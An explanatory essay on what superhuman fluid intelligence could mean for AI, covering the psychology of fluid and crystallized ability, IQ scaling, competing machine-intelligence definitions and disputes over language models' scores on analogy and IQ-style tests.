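# Superhuman fluid intelligence in AI: what the term means and how it might be measured

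## What is fluid intelligence in people, and how is it tested?

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning when stored knowledge does not supply the answer. Psychologists contrast it with crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and practised skills, and the ability to apply them. A machine with superhuman fluid intelligence would solve unfamiliar problems better than some group of people, and would do so by reasoning rather than by recalling more stored answers. The claim is meaningful only if it specifies the group and the measure. The essay *Knowledge Reasoning and Superintelligence* describes an extreme case, a system with an IQ of perhaps 300 whose knowledge of the world stops at the year 600. It would lack most of what a schoolchild knows today but would still reason better than anyone. Although the essay calls this example unrealistic,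 the example separates reasoning ability from knowledge, which are always mixed in people.

### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the distinction between fluid and crystallized ability in 1943. He thought that the intelligence tests of his day rewarded schooling and verbal skill, and he wanted one that did not. Brown (2016) quotes his definitions in *Hebb and Cattell*. Fluid ability is a "purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", where fundaments are the things being related. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgment in a particular field. Fluid ability originally formed these habits, but using them no longer requires insight.

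Much of this came from Donald Hebb, who had tested epilepsy patients in Montreal after brain surgery. Eight years after an operation on his right temporal lobe, one man scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on mazes, block patterns and other nonverbal tests. Another patient's measured IQ rose from 83 to 94 after he lost both frontal lobes. Hebb came to think that a person may need intellectual power to find a better response for the first time, but not to keep producing it, so earlier learning can sustain an adult's score. He called the intellectual power "intelligence A" and the earlier learning "intelligence B". Brown concludes from the two men's letters that Cattell adopted Hebb's idea and renamed it.

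### The statistical evidence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman used the letter *g* for whatever the tests have in common. Some tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, so they form clusters. Researchers usually use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would together reproduce the correlations. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, report that in many studies several factors describe the data better than one.

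Cattell's student John Horn extended the division to include processing speed, short-term memory, visual-spatial processing and other abilities. Kaufman (2021) notes in *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* that Horn and John Carroll used different methods but arrived at essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities. Test makers now use a merged scheme named after Cattell, Horn and Carroll, in which fluid reasoning is one of 17 abilities. Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*, however. McGrew (2023), who worked with both, recalls in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that Horn considered *g* a statistical abstraction with nothing in the brain behind it, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological.

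Critics point out that the fluid factor nearly coincides with *g*, as Ghisletta and Lecerf acknowledge, which makes it hard to treat as a separate ability. Johnson and Bouchard (2005), in *The structure of human intelligence*, gave 42 tests to 436 adults and argued for dividing intelligence into verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities instead. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, use network models, which map the links between tests without needing to assume a hidden general ability. Factor analysis supports more than one ability, but it does not by itself show that fluid and crystallized intelligence are the right way to divide them.

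Age separates fluid and crystallized ability more clearly. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, analysed 1,660 American adults who took the newest Wechsler adult battery, a standard clinical IQ test, and scored everyone against people aged 25 to 34. Adjusted for education, fluid reasoning was highest in the youngest group, at 101.2 for ages 20 to 24. It fell to 95.0 by ages 45 to 54 and to 78.1 by ages 85 to 90. Verbal comprehension, the battery's measure of crystallized ability, peaked at 103.7 in the 45 to 54 group and was still 103.5 in the late seventies. The age groups were born in different decades, so some of the gap could come from upbringing. But Kaufman describes studies that sampled the same birth cohorts twelve years apart and found much the same curves. A more serious problem is that most fluid tests have a time limit and people slow down with age,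 so part of the apparent loss of reasoning may be loss of speed.

### Investment theory

Cattell also proposed that people develop crystallized ability by using fluid ability to learn, a view psychologists call investment theory. For example, a child first has to reason about how fractions behave, but later can follow the procedure from habit without repeating that reasoning. Opportunity matters too. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* cites work suggesting that children from better-off homes have more chances to turn fluid ability into knowledge.

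The theory predicts that children who reason well now should gain more knowledge later, but the evidence is mixed. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart, and found that earlier fluid ability did not significantly predict the change in crystallized ability. A null result from one sample over a short period does not refute the theory. However, the earlier studies that *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reviews also have conflicting results, and some found only the reverse pattern. The same paper describes a rival account, mutualism, in which basic abilities help one another grow over the years.

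On either account, the abilities are linked in people, so a large vocabulary is decent evidence that a person reasons well. This inference depends on how people acquire knowledge, and it may not hold for a system that acquired its knowledge differently.

### A matrix puzzle, worked through

John Raven, a student of Spearman's, designed the best-known test of fluid ability, Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each problem is a three-by-three grid with the bottom right cell missing, and the test-taker picks the missing cell from eight candidates. Here is an invented item of the same type, in words instead of drawings.

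| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, 1 dot, tail | hexagon, 2 dots, tail | star, 3 dots, no tail |
| Row 2 | hexagon, 2 dots, no tail | star, 3 dots, tail | circle, 4 dots, tail |
| Row 3 | star, 3 dots, tail | circle, 4 dots, no tail | ? |

The outlines in every row are a circle, a hexagon and a star, and the third row still lacks a hexagon. The number of dots goes up by one with each step to the right, so the missing figure has five. The rule for the tail is harder to find by comparing each cell with the next, because one cell in every row has no tail. Each row contains exactly two tails, and the third row has only one so far, so the answer is a hexagon with five dots and a tail. A solver who found only the first two rules could not choose between that figure and the same figure without a tail. Some of the wrong candidates in Raven's test similarly fit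 an incomplete set of rules.

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, tracked the eye movements of 12 university students who talked aloud while solving 34 Raven problems. Both strong and weak solvers found the rules one at a time. They compared pairs of neighbouring cells until they settled on a rule, then went back over the row for the next one. Students stated a rule about every 10 seconds on problems with two rules and about every 24 seconds on problems with three. The average error rate rose from 16% on problems with one rule to 59% on those with three or four.

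On this analysis, the better students stood out partly because they could find abstract rules like the one about tails, and partly because they were better at goal management, which means keeping track of which features a rule already explains, which remain, and where to go back to if a guess fails. To test the role of goal management, Carpenter and colleagues gave 45 students the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. They taught the students a winning strategy beforehand, so the students had little left to discover and mostly had to keep track of their goals. Errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's test, which is nearly as high as the usual correlation between the same people's scores when they take Raven's test twice. Without the nine lowest scorers, the correlation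 was 0.57.

Unsworth and Engle (2005) discuss studies which suggest that an item's difficulty contributes little to the link between performance on fluid intelligence tests and working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. This doesn't fit well with the idea that memory load is the main factor, because harder problems should then show the strongest link.

Carpenter and colleagues also wrote two computer programs to test whether their account was sufficient. The first, FAIRAVEN, solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student. The second, BETTERAVEN, kept better track of its goals and could match a figure in one cell with an absence in another. It solved 32, about as many as the best student. When the researchers restricted it so that any rule beyond the third pushed goals out of its memory, it solved 11 fewer problems. When they deleted the two-out-of-three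 rule, it solved nine fewer, the same total as FAIRAVEN.

The last result, in which one stored rule accounted for the whole gap between a median student and the best one, deserves some suspicion. Carpenter and colleagues warn against making too much of it, because the nine problems also demanded good goal management. But they concede that both programs started with a list of possible rules and only had to recognise which ones applied, and that people had written the descriptions of the figures for them. So by 1990 a program could match the best student in a small sample on a test of fluid ability, but people had put in much of the relevant knowledge by hand.

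Knowledge helps people on the test as well. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study in which sixth-graders improved their scores on an easier set of Raven problems after lessons in a general strategy, and they expect that long practice would make goal management routine. No test can fully meet the definition in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, which describes fluid reasoning as solving novel problems without using any previously learned information. To solve even the item above, a person must be able to count and know to read along the rows. Matrix problems require little knowledge, and roughly the same amount from each test-taker, but only while the format is fairly new to them.

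### What an IQ score says

Test publishers convert the number of correct answers into an IQ score because the raw number means little by itself. They give the test to a large sample chosen to resemble the population, find what share of people of the same age score below each raw score, and place that share on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The formula is IQ = 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average. Someone who scores higher than 84% of their age group gets an IQ of 115, and someone who scores higher than about 98% gets 130.

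The resulting score ranks a person against other people. It doesn't measure reasoning in fixed units, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, and we can't say that going from 100 to 115 takes as much extra ability as going from 115 to 130. The rank also depends on the comparison group. In the data of Winter and colleagues, people aged 85 to 90 averaged 78.1 in fluid reasoning when compared with young adults. Compared with their own age group, they average about 100 for the same performance, because the average for each age group is set to 100. The comparison also changes between generations, since raw scores rose through much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect) and each new set of norms reset the average to 100.

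Very high IQ scores are hard to calibrate because so few people reach them. In a sample of 1,660 people, the bell curve predicts about two scores above 145 and most likely none above 160. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above the mean. The curve predicts a score that high in roughly one person in 10<sup>40</sup>, and only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. *Knowledge Reasoning and Superintelligence* hedges its own figure for this reason. Outscoring everyone in the norm sample would show that a machine was better than them on that test, but the norms could not be used to measure how much better.

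### Terms for testing machines

Computer scientists have adopted both the concept of fluid intelligence and the tests for it. *Towards Fluid Machine Intelligence*, for instance, challenged AI researchers to build systems that could take an entire test of the kind schools use to select gifted children.

Most of the current argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings. Developers train it to predict text and then usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem, including writing those steps, as distinct from the power used to train it. Increasing test-time compute is a little like giving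 a student forty minutes for the matrices instead of five.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Public tasks can end up in the text that later models learn from, so designers often keep some secret as a held-out test set that nobody can train on. A model always takes a test through a harness, the software that controls what it sees, what it remembers and how it acts. The same model could well score differently if one harness showed it the puzzle above as a picture and allowed a single reply, while another supplied the written table and let it keep notes and check its answer.

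## What can fluid intelligence mean for a machine?

Whether BETTERAVEN, the 1990 program with a ready-made list of rules, showed fluid intelligence depends on what the term means for a machine. Researchers have since proposed several definitions, and they disagree about such cases. Much of the disagreement is over whether it matters how a system got an ability: how much knowledge its builders put in, how much practice it had, and how much computing it needs for each answer.

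### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is not intelligence. He used chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays well learned it with some more general ability. That inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because engineers had worked out its method in advance. Researchers learned how to build a chess program but little about human thought.

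According to Chollet, developers can give a system skill at a task through training data or through priors, which are what the system knows or assumes before it meets the task. His extreme example is a program that stores situations with good responses and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game while barely generalizing. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

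Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. He offers this as a useful goal for researchers, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that such efficiency is all people mean by intelligence but accepts that it is a manifestation of it. That seems about right. Chollet's definition also covers more than fluid intelligence, since it includes memory and built-in assumptions about how to learn.

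### Chollet's formula

The formal version separates the learner from what it produces. An "intelligent system" trains on a task and generates a "skill program", a fixed procedure for doing that task. The skill program is then tested without the intelligent system. For a chess-playing network, the training procedure would be the intelligent system and the finished player would be the skill program. Intelligence is therefore a property of the training procedure, however skilled the player is.

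Chollet measures knowledge by program length. He writes *H*(*s*) for the length of the shortest program that produces some data *s*, and *H*(*s* | *t*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when *t* is available for free. A million zeros have a very small *H*, because a short loop can print them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough. The main terms are then:

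- Priors, *P*: the share of *S* that the untrained system already supplies, or [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | initial system)] / *H*(*S*).
- Experience, *E*: the amount by which the data at each training step could shorten what remains to be found of *S*, given what the system has learned so far. Chollet adds this up over all the steps and divides by *H*(*S*).
- Generalization difficulty, *GD*: the share of *S* that is still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training material.
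- Scope: the set of tasks over which the evaluator wants to measure intelligence.

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The generalization difficulty would be zero if the shortest rule for the training points also labelled the test point correctly.

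The intelligence of a system over a scope is

*I* = Avg<sub>*T*</sub> [ *ω<sub>T</sub>* · *θ<sub>T</sub>* · Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p<sub>C</sub>* · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *T* runs over the tasks in the scope, *θ<sub>T</sub>* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω<sub>T</sub>* is the value the evaluator places on solving it. *C* runs over the possible courses of training that bring the system to that level, each with probability *p<sub>C</sub>*. If the system only sometimes reaches that level, these probabilities add up to less than one, which lowers its score.

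For a worked example with invented numbers, take a single task, set its value and skill level to 1, and suppose that every system is certain to succeed. The score is then just *GD* / (*P* + *E*). Three systems end up with the same skill:

| System | Training examples | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
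| Slow learner | 100 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Preloaded system | 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The quick learner's builders gave it a tenth of the solution, and ten examples gave it another four tenths. It had to generalize to get the remaining half. The slow learner went through the same ten examples ten times. An example keeps counting as experience until the learner has absorbed it, so the total can exceed 1. The slow learner's score is about an eighth of the quick learner's, rather than a tenth, because the denominator also includes priors, which are the same for both.

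The preloaded system has the lowest score even though it needed only one example. Its builders' knowledge lowers its score in two ways. It raises the denominator, and it reduces the numerator because a system that starts with 90% of the solution has at most 10% left to generalize. BETTERAVEN was probably a preloaded system of this kind.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because no procedure finds the shortest program in general. Chollet concedes that measuring all of a system's priors would also be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that have similar priors and reach the same level of skill on the same tasks, and asking which needed less experience. For comparisons with people, he wants tests that assume only the knowledge he thinks humans are born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles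 on that basis.

The formula leaves out computing power. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that someone could add, but the current formula gives the same score to a model that runs for a second and a model that runs for a month if they learned from the same information.

What counts as a prior is also unresolved. Chollet writes that built-in assumptions about how to learn are part of intelligence, so a test should not control for them. But *P* covers anything in the initial system that shortens the solution, including the learning procedure. He admits that the line between knowing things and knowing how to learn is partly subjective. This matters a great deal for language models, because training on text could supply both facts and general methods of inference. However, knowledge that is irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to *P*, so language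 models could in principle score well on tasks where their training doesn't help. Such tasks are hard to find, and it is hard to show that they are unlike the training data.

### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had earlier proposed a measure that takes no account of what the builders put in. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, condensed many expert definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into mathematics. An agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons, takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Universal intelligence is its expected reward summed over every environment whose rules a computer could carry out:

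Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same idea as Chollet's *H*. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments contribute most. Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, and chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

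The weights have to be unequal because it is impossible to average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already assume it. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Matrix puzzles also rely on the principle, since some complicated rule could always make another candidate answer correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that criticism is right, the weights must be chosen some other way, and the choice could change which of two agents scores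 higher.

Speed of learning affects an agent's score. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the reward halves with each turn. An agent that takes ten turns longer than another to notice the pattern collects only about a thousandth as much. But an agent programmed to alternate collects every reward without learning anything. When rewards come early, the programmed agent would therefore score highest, followed by the quick learner and then the slow one, whereas Chollet's formula ranks the programmed agent last.

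Legg and Hutter's measure sums performance over all environments, so preloaded knowledge of one task adds little to a system's score, but it still counts. They write that if a system did well everywhere by using an impossibly large table of precomputed answers, they would not care how it did so. The same table would score close to zero on Chollet's measure, because a system with every answer stored doesn't need to generalize.

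To defend this, they argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They regard efficiency as an important engineering goal but not as part of intelligence. The argument is fairly convincing about brain size and computing power, but less so about stored answers, because people do change their opinion of an exam result when they find out that the candidate had already seen the paper.

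Universal intelligence is no easier to calculate than Chollet's measure. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) noted that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward, and looked for a workable approximation. Program length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter expect this to make little difference for highly capable agents.

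It is unclear where people would rank on this scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Chollet also sees human intelligence as specialised, but he concludes that a test should use human tasks as its frame of reference. He cites studies of the travelling salesman problem, which involves planning a tour through a set of points. People find nearly the shortest tour when there are few points, but when the goal is the longest tour, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. A machine could therefore be superhuman by Legg and Hutter's measure because it does well in environments that people have no reason to care about.

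### What a system knows and what it can work out

The essay that imagined a genius with the knowledge of the year 600 uses a definition that depends on how much a system thinks. Crystallized intelligence, on this view, is the performance a system reaches with very little thought, such as when a neural network produces an answer in a single pass from input to output. Fluid intelligence is the improvement from using all the computing power and search methods the system has:

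fluid intelligence = performance with full thinking − performance with minimal thinking

The essay illustrates this with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo's policy network looks at a position and suggests promising moves in one pass, which it first learned from games between human experts. Monte Carlo tree search then explores how the game might continue after each suggestion, and spends more computation on the lines that look good. The policy network can play without the search, and any playing strength the search adds is fluid intelligence in this sense. For language models, the comparison would be between answering at once and reasoning at length first.

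This definition is much easier to apply than the two formulas, because a researcher can run the same model with different amounts of test-time compute and compare the scores without having to find any shortest programs. The definition also accounts for computing power, which neither formula does.

However, the gain from thinking can come from practised procedure as well as from reasoning about something new. A model that multiplies two long numbers step by step will do far better than one that guesses, but it may only be following a method that schoolchildren learn.

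The size of the gain is also a poor way to compare systems. AlphaGo used its search to play games against itself, and training on those games improved the policy network, so moves that once required search could become the network's first suggestion. Suppose a language model scores 30% when it answers at once and 80% when it thinks. Its developers then train it on its own best reasoning, and the scores rise to 75% and 90%. By this definition its fluid intelligence has dropped from 50 points to 15, even though both scores have improved.

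Finally, the search relies on the network to decide where to look, so the gain from thinking depends on stored knowledge. The essay concedes that this makes it hard to define the two separately.

### The human ability model as a checklist

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adopts psychologists' model of human abilities instead of building a new measure. People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many ways, and the paper defines it as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. The psychologist Kevin McGrew is a coauthor.

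They adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme into ten domains worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. On-the-spot reasoning corresponds to fluid intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as flexible control of attention to solve novel problems that a person could not solve by relying exclusively on learned habits and schemas. They divide its ten points among five abilities, and scored two OpenAI models on each:

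| Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction: drawing conclusions that must follow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction: finding the rule behind what one observes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind: working out what others think or want | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning: finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation: inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 1 | 0 | 0 |

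Over all ten domains, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These scores are now too old to describe the best models, but they show what the method can detect. GPT-4 got 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none for reasoning, a profile that would be very strange in a person and that a single total would not show.

The scheme does not record how a system acquired an ability. The quick learner, the slow learner and the preloaded system would get the same marks for the task they mastered, and would differ only on items that require learning during the test, such as the single point for adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in the training data, and advise testers to reword questions or use similar but distinct ones. That should catch memorised answers, but it would not show how much a model had trained on that type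 of question.

The scale also stops at the level of a highly proficient adult, so it cannot measure how far a system exceeds people. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A system might score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If the comparison is apt, adding up points is the wrong way to combine the domains, though they also recommend reporting the whole profile.

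*A Definition of AGI* also describes "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a weakness and hides it. Its main example is a model that keeps a huge amount of text in its context window because it can't store new memories. Knowing many worked solutions could similarly hide weak reasoning, because the model would rarely have to find a new one.

### The objection that there is no single scale

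Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no one can rank all intelligent systems from less to more intelligent. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and there is no natural way to count them or decide how much each should matter. They say one model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible gives it a very different score. They add that fluid and crystallized intelligence are so different that any weighting of one against the other would be arbitrary.

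In an invented example, system A scores 9 for reasoning and 3 for memory, and system B scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 6 to 5.5, but if memory counts double, B is ahead, about 5.7 to 5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, sometimes combining brilliant insights with mistakes that hardly anyone would make. They give the example of image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. The classifiers may be responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see, though critics took the errors as proof that they had understood nothing. People fall for optical illusions too, and no one takes this to mean that they lack intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on one task does not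 show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ score does not show that it has abilities beyond the test.

Legg and Hutter could reply that their weights come from program length, not from anyone's opinion about what matters. But the ranking can depend on which programming language is used, so an arbitrary choice remains, though it is harder to see. Chollet's answer is better. He agrees that the value of a scope is subjective and asks researchers to state which scope they are using. Some rankings also stay the same under any choice of weights. For example, a system that scored 10 for reasoning and 7 for memory would always rank above both A and B.

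The objection is strong against claims that a machine is more intelligent than people overall, and weaker against a claim about one ability on one stated measure. It still partly applies to the narrower claim, because fluid intelligence also has parts that have to be weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues give induction four times the weight of planning, and someone else could reasonably choose different weights.

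### Adaptation in place of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that researchers should give up generality as a goal. They say people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with an ordinary chess program.

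They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They think specialised systems will usually outperform general ones because resources are limited, and cite AlphaFold, which made major progress in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that problem.

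Part of Goldfeder and colleagues' case is that the rival definitions fail. They reject Legg and Hutter's as infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. This would be a good objection to universal intelligence as a goal, but it is a weaker one to its use as a measure, because a scale can rank systems even if none of them can reach the top. They reject Chollet's as inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general "only in a limited sense". That objection applies to the word "general", not to his formula. They also say that their own definition is closest to his.

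Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the argument about human specialisation confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's time and memory are always limited, and that under those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do without limits, but the limits matter more when testing actual machines.

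Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful. A more serious gap is that speed of learning does not control for priors. The preloaded system learned its task from one example because it already knew nearly everything, so it would count as the most adaptable of the three. They would probably accept this, because they hope systems will learn fast by first absorbing generic knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data. That may be a good way to build useful AI, but we could not tell from such a system's speed alone whether it was reasoning well or had just seen something similar before.

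The definitions differ in what they hold fixed, and so they favour different systems in the worked example.

| Definition | What it holds fixed | What would count as evidence | Leader among the three example systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-acquisition efficiency ­– Chollet | Scope, level of skill and, in practice, priors | Reaching the same skill from less experience | Quick learner |
| Universal intelligence – Legg and Hutter | The environments and their weights | High reward across a large sample of environments, however the system earns it | Preloaded system, in an environment with early rewards |
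| Gain from thinking | The system and its stored knowledge | Better results when the same system has more test-time compute | Unknown without a test of each at different amounts of thinking |
| Human ability profile – Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities and the standard of a well-educated adult | Good marks for on-the-spot reasoning on new or reworded questions | None, since all three have the same skill |
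| Strange intelligence – Chilson and Schwitzgebel | The goals and environments that a particular claim is about | Results on many kinds of task, reported separately | No overall leader |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence – Goldfeder and colleagues | A set of useful tasks, not yet defined, and a level of skill above the human one | Learning new tasks to that level in less time | Preloaded system |

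## Why does a high score on a human reasoning test not settle the matter?

The easiest way to look for fluid intelligence in a machine is to give it a reasoning test designed for people and compare its score with theirs. A high score shows that the machine can answer the questions, but not how it found the answers, and most of the definitions above depend on how it found them. Psychologists can usually infer a person's ability from the score, because the people who take the test have similar minds and have seen few puzzles of that kind. As soon as language models did well on these tests, researchers began to argue about whether the same inference works for them.

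### The dispute over analogy tests

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 several tests of analogy, the ability to see that two situations share a structure. One of them, the Digit Matrices, replaced the figures in Raven's test with digits. In an easy problem the rows might be 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. The researchers made up the problem set so that GPT-3 could not have seen it. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 university students, although the best student got every problem right. It also beat the average of 57 students on letter-string problems, such as changing i j k l in the same way that a b c d changes to a b c e, which most people answer with i j k m.

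GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the types of problem that the students found harder. Its accuracy across problem types correlated with theirs at 0.70 for letter strings and 0.39 for matrices. Webb and colleagues saw signs of a human-like process in this, but the matrix correlation is fairly weak support because it leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted that the problems were new to GPT-3 and reported that it failed on simple variations that people could still solve. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this experiment. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, printed the new order above each problem and asked the same kinds of question. For example, in an alphabet that starts a u c d e, a u c d changes to a u c e. They also invented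 alphabets of symbols. For the matrices, they either moved the blank to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Average accuracy | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets together | 75% | 35% | 45% |
| Digit matrices, original form | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, blank in a random cell | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |

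On the simplest letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became stranger. But using symbols in the matrices made little difference to people or models, and people also did badly on harder letter strings.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabets tested counting. To find the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to work out positions in a list, and language models of the time were bad at that. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people. This is a good answer for the letter strings, but it doesn't obviously cover the matrices with a moved blank, which Lewis and Mitchell reported later.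 GPT-4 correctly identified where the blank was in all nine of their checks, yet its score fell by 33 percentage points when the blank was moved.

The models in this dispute are long out of date, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts that did not ask for written-out reasoning. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found the same kind of decline in Meta's later Llama-3.1 70B, but that model is now old too. The dispute is still useful because it shows how easily a change to the test reversed the result. GPT-4 scored nine points higher than people on the original matrices but 29 points lower when the blank was moved, so anyone who had run only one version would have confidently drawn a conclusion that the other version contradicted.

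### Newer results on IQ-style tests

TrackingAI, a website that gives AI models IQ tests, uses a public puzzle test from Mensa Norway. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that two models, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro, shared the top score of 145 in April 2026. Taken at face value, that score is higher than about 99.9% of people would get.

TrackingAI also has an offline test, with questions that it keeps off the internet. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, scored 136 on the Mensa test and 116 on the offline one. The first score would put it above roughly 99% of people and the second above 86%. AIgazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests* reports scores of 136 and 126 for Grok-4 Expert Mode. We would expect these gaps if the models had seen the public questions in training,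 but they could also arise because the offline test is harder or has different norms.

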